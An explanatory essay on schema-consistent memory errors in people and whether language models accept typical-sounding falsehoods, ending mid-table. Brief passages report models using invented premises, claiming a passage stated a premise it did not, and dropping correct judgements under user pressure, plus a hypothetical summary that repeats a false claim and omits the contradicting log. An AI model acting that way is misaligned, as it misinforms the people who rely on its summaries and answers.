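# Schema-consistent errors: why typical-sounding falsehoods get past language models

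## What is a schema-consistent error, and what would count as one in a language model?

A schema-consistent error is a mistake that adds a detail general knowledge leads one to expect, or substitutes such a detail for what was there. Psychologists have studied these errors in human memory for about a century. Researchers now ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them too, and whether a false claim gets past a model more easily when it sounds typical.

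In a 1981 experiment, participants waited briefly in a professor's office and later, in another room, listed what had been in it. Some participants listed books, though the office had none. In *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, Brewer and Nakamura (1984) attributed this schema-consistent error to the participants' general knowledge of offices.

In a hypothetical case, a building manager gives a language model a long safety file and asks for a one-page summary. One line in the file reads "Staff tested the fire alarms every month," but the test log at the back shows no test between March and September. The model repeats the line in its summary and leaves out the log. If the line had said, just as falsely, that staff tested the alarms by lighting small fires in the lobby, the model might have flagged it. The model may have repeated the false claim partly because its wording was routine,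 but a single summary cannot show that.

### Schemas

The English psychologist Frederic Bartlett established the term "schema" in memory research with his book *Remembering* (1932). He defined a schema as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences", meaning stored general knowledge of what a kind of place, event or text usually contains. Bartlett had English students read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it from memory. Their versions drifted toward what an English reader would expect. For example, one student replaced "paddling a canoe" with a rowing boat. Bartlett thought people actively fit new material to old knowledge, mostly without noticing.

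For decades nobody managed to reproduce Bartlett's result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) finally did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people on the same story after 15 minutes and after a week, then retested as many as they could reach after six months. People distorted a larger share of what they recalled after longer delays.

But Bartlett's readers also remembered some odd, trivial details accurately, and Brewer and Nakamura argue that his own data fit a mixed account, in which recall combines traces of the particular event with general knowledge. In 1975, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the general knowledge more mechanically, as schemas with slots. Each slot has a default value that stays in place until specific information replaces it. The default for a ceiling is plaster, so a person who sat under acoustic tiles may later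 recall plaster.

### Typicality and its neighbours

Typicality is how well a claim or item fits what is usual for its context or genre, whether or not it is true. "The office had books in it" is typical of professors' offices but was false of that one. Several other properties often correlate with typicality, and an experiment that doesn't separate them may measure the wrong one.

Typicality is different from possibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) sort events into four grades. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible, and using yesterday is inconceivable. "She chilled the drink using snow" is therefore atypical but possible.

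Typicality is harder to separate from the relatedness of words. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" describes a typical event. Replacing "doctor" with "guest" makes the event odd but possible. Replacing it with "medication" makes the event impossible, even though the word is related to the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared pairs like the "guest" and "medication" sentences. Every model they tested gave the impossible but related sentence the higher probability at least half the time. These were fairly small open models, trained only to predict text, so the result is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 would do. It is still a good reason to hold relatedness fixed when testing for typicality.

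How often a statement appears in text is also a poor measure of how typical it is. "The banana is yellow" describes something typical, but people seldom write it. Writers leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual, which researchers call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) makes the wider point that how often texts describe an event does not reliably predict how often it happens. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large models can partly make up for this bias.

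According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), researchers usually measure how plausible an event is by asking people. The office experiment measured typicality in a similar way. A separate group rated how far they would expect each object in such a room, and those ratings correlated with how strongly the visitors "recognised" objects that had never been there. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that language models' probabilities broadly agree with people's ratings of how likely events are. But if we used a model's own probabilities instead of human ratings to measure typicality, the claim that models give typical sentences high probability would be true by definition.

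### How a language model assigns probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, so that the tokens that did come next in the training text get higher probability. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps, and researchers usually add logarithms instead:

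log P(sentence) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Suppose that after "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.08 and "guest" a probability of 0.0002. If the rest of the sentence is equally probable in both versions, the "doctor" version is 400 times as probable overall. Truth affects these probabilities only through its influence on what people write and what the model learns from it.

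*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes how the internal states of trained models come to separate true statements from false ones. According to the paper, the model retrieves a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the contrast between that fact and the word in the text becomes a usable signal that the statement is false.

That mechanism draws on parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights through training. The context is the text or images in the current prompt. "Rome is the capital of France" conflicts with parametric knowledge. The line about monthly fire-alarm tests conflicts only with the context, because the weights hold the general pattern that buildings test their alarms on a schedule but nothing about this particular building. If a model makes schema-consistent errors, they should appear in cases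 where its general knowledge of a category outweighs specific evidence about one member of it.

### Three senses of acceptance

A model can accept a false claim by giving it high probability, judging it true, or using it in an answer. "Judging" here means that the model answers "true" or "yes" when asked about the claim, and implies nothing about an inner life.

To measure probability, researchers commonly compare two sentences that differ in one targeted respect, so that length and most other influences cancel out. To measure judgement, they put the claim into a prompt and ask the model about it. They can use the answer itself or compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared the two methods and warned against substituting one for the other.

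A model's probabilities can be more or less accurate than its answers to direct questions. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, gave 17 models pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasised, so that one sentence suited the situation and the other did not. Every model assigned the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. But small models did badly when asked to choose, while some larger ones did far better when asked than their probabilities suggested. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so the unusual style distorts the probabilities. A low probability may therefore reflect odd formatting rather than doubt. Lepori and colleagues found a related gap in models with at least two billion parameters, where directions in the models' internal states matched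 or beat sentence probability at separating the probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable.

Testing whether a model uses a falsehood requires a task in which the falsehood would affect the answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from an arithmetic problem that lacks a price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that nobody could work out the total in dollars. When it began by supposing, with no basis in the problem, that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. One could defend this as going along with a supposition, but that defence is weaker for some reading-comprehension items, where models wrote that the passage itself stated the invented premise. The comparison varied whether a premise was usable, not how typical it was, so it illustrates use but doesn't show whether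 typicality has an effect.

A model can also make a correct judgement and then fail to use it. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, five models named the flaw in an argument in 77 to 91 percent of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that ignored it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report closer agreement between judgement and use in the strongest models. They asked for 16 probability estimates and decisions about each case, in settings that included kidney-disease screening and a game of hidden roles. A single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers well in highly capable models, but much less well in weaker ones. However, their prompts made the uncertain fact explicit, whereas a model summarising a safety file is not asked whether line 212 is true.

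### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The simplest way to summarize which claims a model accepts and rejects is with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that it accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false claims that it accepts. Memory experiments use the same two rates for old and new items. Accuracy on false claims alone is of little use because a model that always says no would score perfectly on them, as *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models handle claims about location, points out.

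Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying perception, turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the model tells true from false. The decision criterion, c, measures how much evidence it needs before it says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the standard formulas to language models:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

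Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. The value of c is negative when answers lean toward yes and positive when they lean toward no.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an example that applies directly here. Suppose a model accepts 93.32 percent of true claims and 30.85 percent of false ones. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.00 and c is −0.50. If the model becomes stricter and c moves to 0, it accepts 84.13 percent of true claims and 15.87 percent of false ones. The false-alarm rate almost halves, but d′ is still 2.00, so the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones hasn't changed.

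*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a score of 98.2 percent, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1 percent of the hazards. The study subtracts one figure from the other, but they are on different scales. The classifier's score measures discrimination across all possible criteria for calling a case hazardous, whereas the 45.1 percent is a hit rate at a single criterion. Part of the gap could therefore come from the model applying a strict criterion in its answers.

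The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false items. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models over 168,000 trials, using the probability of each answer as the evidence, and found unequal spreads in every condition. When the spreads are unequal, d′ shifts with the criterion, so the two measures are no longer fully independent. The formulas also have a ceiling problem. When the hit rate is close to 100 percent for every model, as it was in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), differences in d′ only reflect differences in false alarms.

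### The exact question

Among false claims only, does acceptance rise with independently rated typicality?

The restriction to false claims matters because typical claims are more often true, so a model that accepts them more readily overall may just be right more often. "Independently" means that the ratings come from people who have not seen the model's answers. Acceptance must refer to one specified measure at a time, because a model may assign high probability to a falsehood that it would reject if asked.

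Detecting schema-consistent errors in a language model requires comparing how often it accepts typical and unusual falsehoods, because its overall error rate can hide the difference. Suppose two models are tested on equal numbers of each kind, and both accept 40 percent of the false claims overall. The first accepts 40 percent of each kind, while the second accepts 60 percent of the typical falsehoods and 20 percent of the unusual ones, so only the second shows the effect. Typical falsehoods may also be closer to the truth or harder to check, which could explain the difference, so a fair test has to match the claims on those factors too.

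Explaining why a model accepts more false claims when they sound typical requires looking at true claims too. If the model also accepts typical true claims more readily, by a similar amount on the z scale, it is applying a looser criterion to anything that sounds normal. If acceptance rises only for the false claims, the model has become worse at telling true from false when claims sound normal. In both cases the model is more likely to accept a falsehood that sounds typical, but the two problems need different fixes.

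Random errors are not biased toward what is typical. If Bartlett's student had remembered the canoe as a kettle, there would be no reason to attribute the error to a schema. Likewise, a model that loses track of a long file should miss strange falsehoods about as often as routine ones.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, biases a model's errors toward what the user says rather than what is typical of the genre. In *CausalT5k*, strong models that judged correctly when asked neutrally abandoned those judgements under pressure from the user. An experimenter can separate sycophancy from schema-consistent error by keeping the false claims fixed and varying whether the user endorses them. A sycophantic model should accept even a bizarre claim if the user insists on it. The manager with the safety file did not insist on anything. If typical falsehoods still get through more often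 than strange ones under those conditions, sycophancy does not explain the difference.

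## How do people come to remember typical things that were never there?

Psychologists can measure false memories most precisely with lists of related words. In 1894 the psychologist E. A. Kirkpatrick described reading common words such as "spool", "thimble" and "knife" to his students. Many of them later reported "thread", "needle" and "fork" as well. Kirkpatrick thought that each word had made the students think of its usual partner, which they then mistook for part of the list.

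Memory for word lists is easier to measure than memory for familiar places, routine events and photographs. But people don't have a schema for a list of words the way they do for an office, so these other kinds of memory are better evidence of whether errors tend toward what is typical.

### Lists of related words

James Deese, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, ran a controlled version in 1959. For each of 36 lists, he chose a target word, such as "foot", and took the 12 words people most often say in reply to it, such as "shoe", "hand", "toe" and "kick". He read students the 12 words without the target and immediately asked them to recall the list. They falsely recalled "needle" 42 percent of the time after hearing its list, but never recalled "butterfly" after hearing its list. Deese was interested in how associations affect recall in general, and he gave the false recalls so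 little importance that he left the paper out of his 1965 book on associations.

Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995), and psychologists now call it the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) paradigm. The target word the experimenter leaves out is called the critical lure. For example, "sleep" is the critical lure for a list of 15 related words that includes "bed", "tired", "awake", "snooze" and "nap".

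In the standard procedure, an experimenter reads the list aloud, and the participants immediately write down all the words they remember, in any order. The experimenter tells them to write only words they are sure were on the list. After several lists, they take a recognition test that mixes words from the lists with new words, and they mark each word as old or new.

Roediger and McDermott began with the six lists that had worked best for Deese, and people recalled the critical lure 40 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with longer lists, they recalled it 55 percent of the time, slightly more often than real words from the middle of a list. When people took the recognition test after recalling the lists, they accepted 81 percent of the lures and 79 percent of the words they had actually heard. They said they could mentally relive hearing 72 percent of the lures they accepted, rather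 than just knowing that the words had been there.

Treating 79 percent as the hit rate and 81 percent as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about −0.07. This means people could not tell the lures from the list words, although they easily rejected unrelated new words.

The effect is unusually reliable. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a review by Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), reports that it appears with as few as four or five related words and can last for months. Researchers have reproduced it in languages as different as Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. People will even say with confidence which of two speakers read out the missing word. Warning them about that word beforehand reduces the effect but does not remove it.

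### What makes a list produce false memories

Researchers build all the lists in the same way, but some produce false recall much more often than others. In 2001 Roediger, McDermott and two colleagues compared 55 lists to find out why. False recall ranged from 1 to 65 percent. The list for "sweet" led 54 percent of people to recall "sweet" falsely, while the list for "bitter", which has several of the same words, led only 1 percent to recall "bitter".

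The best predictor was backward associative strength, which measures how readily the list words bring the lure to mind. To measure it, researchers give people one word at a time and ask for the first word they think of. They record how many people answer with the lure, and then average over the 15 words on the list:

backward strength = [P(lure | word 1) + P(lure | word 2) + … + P(lure | word 15)] / 15

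The average for the "sleep" list is 0.431, so about 43 percent of people say "sleep" in response to a typical word on that list. The average for the "butterfly" list is only 0.045.

Backward strength correlated with false recall at 0.73, so it alone accounts for just over half of the variation between lists. Deese had found a higher correlation, 0.87, for his 36 lists. The other important predictor was how many of the listed words people recalled. The more they recalled, the less often they added the lure (a correlation of −0.43).

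Roediger and his colleagues also tested how long, common and concrete the lure was, how many list words were associates of each other, and how strongly the lure brought the list words to mind. In a regression with all seven predictors, only backward strength and correct recall made significant independent contributions. Together, the seven predictors accounted for 68 percent of the variation in false recall.

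A correlation across ready-made lists could reflect some other property that strongly associated lists share. In *What Factors Underlie Associative and Categorical Memory Illusions*, Knott, Dewhurst and Howe (2012) therefore built lists to vary in backward strength. The stronger lists produced more false memories in both recall and recognition, which makes it much more likely that association causes the effect.

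This is the best human evidence that false memory is graded, meaning that people accept an absent item more often the more strongly the rest of the material points to it. But the correlation between backward strength and false recognition was only 0.43, though people had already tried to recall the lists, which may have affected the result. One clear exception is the list for "king", which includes "queen", "crown" and "throne". It has fairly high backward strength, but only about 10 percent of people falsely recalled "king".

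### Two theories of false memory

Roediger and McDermott explain these results with activation-monitoring theory, in which one process creates errors and another catches them. When people hear "bed", activation spreads to related words in memory, including "sleep". "Tired" and "snooze" add more activation. By the end of the list, "sleep" is highly active, and some people have consciously thought of it. At the test, they have to work out whether they heard the word or only thought of it. This process, called monitoring, takes effort and relies on details such as the sound of a voice, which people usually remember better for things they heard.

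The theory fits both main predictors. Lists with high backward strength activate the lure more, while people who remember the real words well have more detail to compare the lure with. The theory also fits results from older adults and people with Alzheimer's disease. In both groups, activation seems to work normally, but monitoring is poor. They recall fewer list words than young adults, but at least as many lures.

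According to Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store two kinds of memory trace at the same time. A verbatim trace preserves specifics, such as the word "snooze" and the voice that read it. A gist trace preserves the general meaning, in this case that the words were about sleeping. The word "sleep" fits that gist, so a person who relies on gist will accept it, but someone who still has good verbatim traces may notice that "sleep" is not among them and reject it.

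The two theories explain many of the same results, but their predictions differ for lists whose words are closely linked to each other. If gist causes the errors, these lists should produce more of them because their themes are clearer. On the activation account, errors depend mostly on how strongly the words lead to the lure. Knott and colleagues found fewer false memories when the list words had more links among themselves, and the comparison of 55 lists found no relationship. A simple gist account predicts neither result. However, Coane and colleagues also cite studies in which lists with a more coherent theme produced more false memories, so the answer may depend on how researchers define a theme.

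Fuzzy-trace theory better explains the effects of delay. In this theory, verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces, so false memories should outlast true ones. Several studies have found this, though at least one has not.

The bigger difficulty for fuzzy-trace theory is measuring gist. Saying that the "sweet" list has a strong gist because people falsely remember "sweet" would be circular. Roediger and his colleagues suggested using backward strength as an independent measure, but then the two theories make nearly the same predictions for these lists.

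Michael Miller and George Wolford proposed in 1999 that false recognition on these tests occurs because people work out the theme of a list and then apply a looser criterion to any word that fits it, rather than because of a memory error. If so, lures that strongly remind people of the list words should work best. Yet the strength of association from the lure to the list words was almost unrelated to false recall or false recognition. However, all the lists scored fairly high on that measure, and the small variation between them weakens this evidence.

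A stronger objection is that Miller and Wolford's result has another possible explanation. They calculated a more liberal criterion (a lower value of c) for lures than for other words, but other researchers pointed out that the calculation gives the same result if people keep one criterion throughout and the lures feel more familiar. A low c for typical items therefore does not prove that people relaxed their criterion.

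False recognition does not require meaning. According to Coane and colleagues, people falsely recognise made-up words and abstract images after studying similar ones. This is hard to explain by activation or gist, because nobody has prior knowledge of a made-up word. Global matching models can explain it. In these models, people compare a test item with everything they stored from the study phase and add up the similarities. An item that slightly resembles 15 stored items can then feel as familiar as one they studied. So the fact that a person or a model accepts a false item resembling the material does not by itself show that general knowledge caused the error.

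### Offices and restaurants

William Brewer and James Treyens tested the role of general knowledge in memory more directly with the office experiment (*Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, 1981). Visitors spent about 35 seconds in the room and did not know a memory test would follow. Of the 30 people who wrote down what they remembered, 29 listed the desk and the chair, and 9 listed books that were not there.

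Some of those nine people may have had a vivid false memory of books on a shelf, while others may have reasoned that an office must have books. A written list of objects can't show which happened. DRM experiments make it easier to tell by asking people whether they can relive hearing the word. The distinction may not matter much for studying errors, since the books end up on the list either way. It matters for preventing them, because telling people not to guess should help only those who were guessing.

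Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner found similar errors with events in *Scripts in Memory for Text* (1979). A script is a schema for a routine activity, such as eating in a restaurant or visiting a dentist. The researchers first asked people to describe such activities, and the descriptions largely agreed on the actions and their order. They then had people read short stories based on the scripts, with some of the usual actions missing. Readers often confused actions stated in the story with actions only implied by the script. For example, someone who reads that a man ordered a meal, ate it and left might later remember reading that he paid.

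Readers made more of these mistakes when they had read several stories with related scripts, such as one about a dentist and one about a doctor. The extra stories may have strengthened the general script, or readers may have mixed up the stories and remembered an action from the visit to the doctor as part of the visit to the dentist. A falsely remembered action can therefore be typical and still come from a specific story.

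### Associated words and typical things

The critical lure for a word list need not be typical of anything. The "sleep" list contains "awake" because people associate opposites, but being awake is not a typical part of sleeping. In *What Factors Underlie Associative and Categorical Memory Illusions*, Knott and colleagues also used lists of words from a single category, where the lure might be "apple" after a series of other fruits. An associative list for "fruit" could instead include "pie", "basket" and "bowl", which people link with fruit but are not fruits themselves.

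Early studies found more false memories for associative lists than for category lists, but the associative lists also had higher backward strength. Coane and colleagues describe a later comparison in which the difference disappeared once the lists were matched on backward strength. That comparison did not fully separate the two kinds of relation, because its associative lists included some members of the same category. The result still suggests that belonging to the right category adds little once association is equal.

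Schema-driven errors depend on more than association. Books belong in an office because of what people do there. A restaurant schema also includes who does what, such as that the customer, not the waiter, pays the bill. A word list has no roles or events, so it cannot test whether people are sensitive to them.

The graded effect in DRM is therefore only indirect evidence for a graded effect of typicality. Typicality and association usually go together in ordinary life, since things that often occur together also tend to remind people of each other. The office experiment is more direct evidence, because visitors' false recognition of absent objects rose with how expected those objects were. But it used only one room and did not separate expectation from association. A visitor who sees a desk, a chair and a typewriter may think of books because offices usually contain them or because the other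 objects bring them to mind.

### Why people often remember the unexpected

People can remember events that depart from a schema better than events that fit it. In their final experiment, Bower, Black and Turner put interruptions into their stories that got in the way of the character's goal, such as a diner being unable to read the menu because it is in French. Readers remembered these interruptions better than the routine actions around them.

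People may have remembered the interruptions because they mattered to the story. An unexpected detail with no consequences can easily go unnoticed. Only eight of the 30 people in the office experiment recalled the skull that Brewer and Treyens had put there, far fewer than recalled the desk. But people could have listed the desk without remembering it, by guessing from their schema of an office. Such a guess is scored as correct if the object was there and as a false memory if it wasn't.

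In *Memory for Expectancy-Congruent and Expectancy-Incongruent Information* (1992), Charles Stangor and David McMillan pooled dozens of experiments, mostly on memory for people and social groups. On measures that correct for guessing, people remembered information better when it contradicted their expectations. But on recognition tests, they were more willing to say they had seen information that matched their expectations, whether or not they had.

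In signal detection terms, expectations can affect both sensitivity and the criterion. When items are typical, people are worse at telling old from new and more inclined to answer "old". Both effects make people more likely to accept a typical item that was never there, and both help explain why they are less likely to falsely remember a strange one. If there was no skull in the office, people can easily reject "There was a skull in the office" because they expect that they would have remembered it.

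### Memory for the edges of a photograph

Researchers can use photographs to test whether memory shifts toward a typical value on a scale, in this case distance. In *Wide-Angle Memories of Close-Up Scenes* (1989), Helene Intraub and Michael Richardson showed people photographs and later asked them to draw them from memory. The drawings tended to include more of the surroundings than the photographs had shown, an effect Intraub and Richardson called boundary extension.

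Drawings are slow to score and depend on skill, so researchers now more often use a recognition test. They show a photograph, remove it, and then show the same one again. People who say the second one looks closer must be remembering the first as a wider view than it was.

The usual explanation relies on schemas. According to *Boundary Extension in Face Processing*, a limited view activates a mental representation of the layout that people expect beyond its edges. They later mistake part of this layout for something they saw. For example, a close-up of a fire hydrant implies a pavement and a street, and people may remember some of the pavement. This resembles the process described by activation-monitoring theory, in which people generate something themselves and then lose track of where it came from.

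In the early 1990s, Intraub and her colleagues found that people sometimes remember wide-angle pictures as showing less than they did. This error, called boundary contraction, looked like a minor exception for years. But it should never happen if memory only fills in what lies beyond the frame.

Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker challenged that view in 2020 with a much larger and more varied set of photographs, finding contraction as often as extension. In Neuroscience News' *Why images may appear closer, or farther, than they actually are*, Bainbridge suggests that earlier studies kept using the same few kinds of image. She also says many researchers had told her they failed to find boundary extension and set their data aside. If so, the published studies overstate how common the effect is, though her evidence is anecdotal.

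Intraub (2020), in *Searching for boundary extension*, praised the experiments but rejected the conclusion that boundary extension is an artefact of the pictures researchers chose. She denied that anyone had considered the effect universal and that the earlier research had depended on a narrow set of objects against plain backgrounds. She has a good case on the first point, since her own group had reported contraction almost three decades earlier. But this does not explain why contraction, which the name "boundary extension" leaves out, was as common as extension in the larger set.

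### Is the pull toward the usual distance?

The two halves make sense together if memory shifts toward the distance from which people usually see a scene. A very close view would then seem wider in memory and a very distant one narrower. Lin, Hafri and Bonner (2022), in *Scene Memories Are Biased Toward High-Probability Views*, tested this with 10,335 photographs of indoor scenes, each with a depth map that records the distance from the camera to the surface at every pixel. They averaged the distances in each photograph and worked out how common each average depth was.

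The first experiment used 117 photographs from 13 kinds of room. A third were unusually close views, a third near the most common depth, and a third unusually distant. Participants saw each photograph for 150 milliseconds, then scrambled images for 250 milliseconds, and then the same photograph again. Nobody told them that the two photographs were identical. They rated how far away the second one looked, from "much closer" (−2) to "much further" (+2).

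| View | Average rating of the identical second picture | Direction of the memory error |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually close | −0.15 | Remembered as farther away |
| Most common depth | 0.01 | No consistent error |
| Unusually distant | 0.15 | Remembered as closer |

A pull toward the usual depth would produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues attribute it to people combining a noisy memory with prior knowledge of which views are likely. The most common views showed no consistent extension, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that people extend familiar views most because they know best what lies beyond the edges.

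The average shifts are small. A score of 0.15 would result if about one answer in seven moved by a single step and the rest stayed at "the same". The experiment was also small, with 27 people left after exclusions. But the researchers found the same pattern in a follow-up with computer-generated rooms, where they could control the pictures more tightly.

Photographs taken from different distances also differ in other ways, such as how many objects they show. *Perceived Distance Alters Memory for Scene Boundaries* describes seven experiments with 1,100 adults that avoided this problem by changing only how far away a scene appeared. The researchers used a photographic effect called tilt shift, which blurs parts of a picture so that a real street looks like a miniature model seen from nearby. People showed more boundary extension for these pictures than for the originals. Apparent distance therefore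 affects memory on its own, but this does not establish that memory moves toward the usual distance.

Besides distance, a scene's content and the viewer's attention affect how wide a view people remember. *Spatial Scene Memories Are Biased Towards a Fixed Amount of Semantic Information* proposes that memory moves toward a fixed amount of meaningful content. In that study, scenes with little content tended to expand in memory and scenes with a lot tended to contract, even when their depth was the same. *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* found that focusing on objects makes the remembered view narrower. Neither finding rules out a pull toward the usual distance, but both show that distance cannot explain everything.

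*The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes* found no overall bias toward remembering scenes as wider or closer than they were. Its 107 participants looked at scenes from outdoor routes, then picked each one out from versions that differed in viewing distance by steps of a quarter of a metre. The result is good evidence against a general tendency to remember a wider view, but weaker evidence against a pull toward the typical view. If people remembered close scenes as wider and distant scenes as closer, the errors would cancel out in the average. The scenes were also ordinary views along a path, so many may already have been close to the usual distance.

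The evidence does not support the idea that people generally remember more of a scene than they saw. A pull toward the usual viewing distance is better supported, but the first experiment by Lin and colleagues can't show whether memory moved toward the average room or the average picture in the experiment. The most common views were also the middle of the three distances shown, so both would produce much the same errors. A pull toward the average picture is a realistic possibility, because other researchers have shown that changing the set of pictures can change whether a given picture expands or contracts in memory.

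Knowing how far away indoor scenes usually are is also different from having a schema for a particular kind of room. Most of the rooms in the study, apart from bathrooms and furniture stores, had similar ranges of depth, and the experiments were not designed to compare categories. A stricter test would use a distance that is long for a bathroom but short for a furniture store. If people rely on schemas for each kind of room, they should remember the bathroom as closer than it was and the store as farther away.

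## Why would errors lean toward the typical at all?

A person with a vague memory makes smaller errors on average by shifting their answer toward what is typical. Suppose someone vaguely remembers that the back wall of a room was five metres away, but in most rooms of that kind it is about three metres away. Four metres is a better answer than five, because a vague memory of five metres is more likely to come from a somewhat smaller room than from a larger one.

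Bayesian accounts of memory express this reasoning with a formula, Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a probability. The prior is how probable each distance was before the person saw this room. The person combines it with the evidence, which here is the memory trace.

### Combining a memory with a category

For a quantity such as distance or size, the best estimate is a weighted average:

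estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × category mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The trace is the remembered value, and the category mean is the average for things of that kind. Prior variance measures how much members of the category differ, and noise variance measures how far traces tend to be from the true value. The weight w is close to 1 when memory is precise or the category varies widely, and close to 0 when memory is poor or all members are alike.

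If the rooms and the noise both have a standard deviation of one metre, both variances are 1, w is 0.5 and the estimate is four metres. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a metre, its variance is 0.25, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate is 4.6 metres.

Someone who follows this rule will consistently remember large rooms as smaller than they were and small rooms as larger. But with both variances at 1, their average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for someone who trusts the trace alone. The benefit depends on having the right prior. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, argue that experiments with statistically unrepresentative material are unlikely to reveal much about memory in natural settings.

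Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea defended this account in 2000 under the name "category adjustment model". They argued that leaning toward the middle of a category is adaptive because it makes estimates more accurate. Duffy and Smith (2020) re-examined and challenged that work in *On the Category Adjustment Model*. In a reanalysis of later experiments on judging line lengths, people's answers leaned toward the lines they had just seen. In several versions of that analysis, the average of all the lines so far had no significant effect. A lean toward recent items can easily be mistaken for a lean toward typical ones, because recent items are usually typical of the set.

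Everyday objects are a better test, since people know their usual sizes before the experiment starts. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, asked 18 students for the smallest, average and largest size of various fruits and vegetables. They then showed 25 students pictures of these objects for two seconds each, at sizes within the ranges the first group had given. Later, they asked these students to set each picture to the size they remembered. They also used abstract blue shapes in the same sizes as the vegetables.

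In all three categories, people remembered large pictures as too small relative to small ones. Their errors with fruits and vegetables also depended on the particular object. A large strawberry and a small apple can take up the same space on the screen, but people tended to remember objects that were large for their kind as smaller than they were, and objects that were small for their kind as larger. This is close to the test that the room photographs could not provide, because the errors lean toward the usual size for a specific kind of thing.

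Applying the formula to the errors implies that people gave the category mean a weight of about 12 percent for fruits, 19 percent for vegetables and 42 percent for the shapes. The result for shapes did not fit the model. People had no prior knowledge of the shapes, so their prior should have been vague and pulled their answers only weakly toward the mean. Hemmer and Steyvers changed the model so that unfamiliar things also leave noisier memory traces, which makes people rely more on the category. That is plausible, but they made the change after seeing the data and aimed only for a qualitative fit.

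### The same rule for true and false claims

A claim is either true or false, so there is no halfway estimate to give. Bayes' rule instead changes the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is four times as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1/4, or "four to one against".

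Suppose the building manager's file has two versions, one with the false claim that staff tested the fire alarms every month and the other with the false claim that they tested them every day. Before looking at the test log, a reader gives the monthly claim a probability of 0.60 and the daily claim 0.05. The prior odds for the monthly claim are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. If the log's entries are four times as likely when that claim is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 0.27.

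| | Monthly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Prior odds | 1.5 | 0.053 |
| Probability after evidence 4 to 1 against | 0.27 | 0.013 |
| Probability after evidence 1,000 to 1 against | 0.0015 | 0.00005 |

The reader correctly weighed equally strong evidence against both claims but still gives the typical falsehood 21 times the probability of the unusual one. When the evidence is a thousand to one against each claim, both probabilities are almost zero and the difference hardly matters.

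It is tempting to say that acceptance is "in proportion" to typicality, but this is only loosely right. The monthly claim starts out 12 times as probable as the daily one and ends up 21 times as probable, so the probabilities do not stay in proportion. The exact relation is additive in log-odds:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In natural log odds, the two claims start at 0.41 and −2.94. Evidence of four to one against subtracts 1.39 from each, giving −0.98 and −4.33. The gap stays at 3.35 however strong the evidence is. An experiment that measures acceptance in percentage points could therefore show a large effect of typicality with weak evidence and almost none with strong evidence, even if the prior had the same influence throughout.

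### Three predictions

A probability of 0.27 is not yet a decision. A reader who answers "true" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 would reject both claims. But evidence varies from claim to claim and sometimes points the wrong way, and a typical claim needs less support to get past 0.5. In signal detection terms, the prior moves the criterion. If the evidence is equally noisy for true and false claims, the best criterion is:

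c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

The table applies this to many claims with each prior, first with an unclear record (d′ = 2) and then with a clear one (d′ = 4).

| Prior | Record | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
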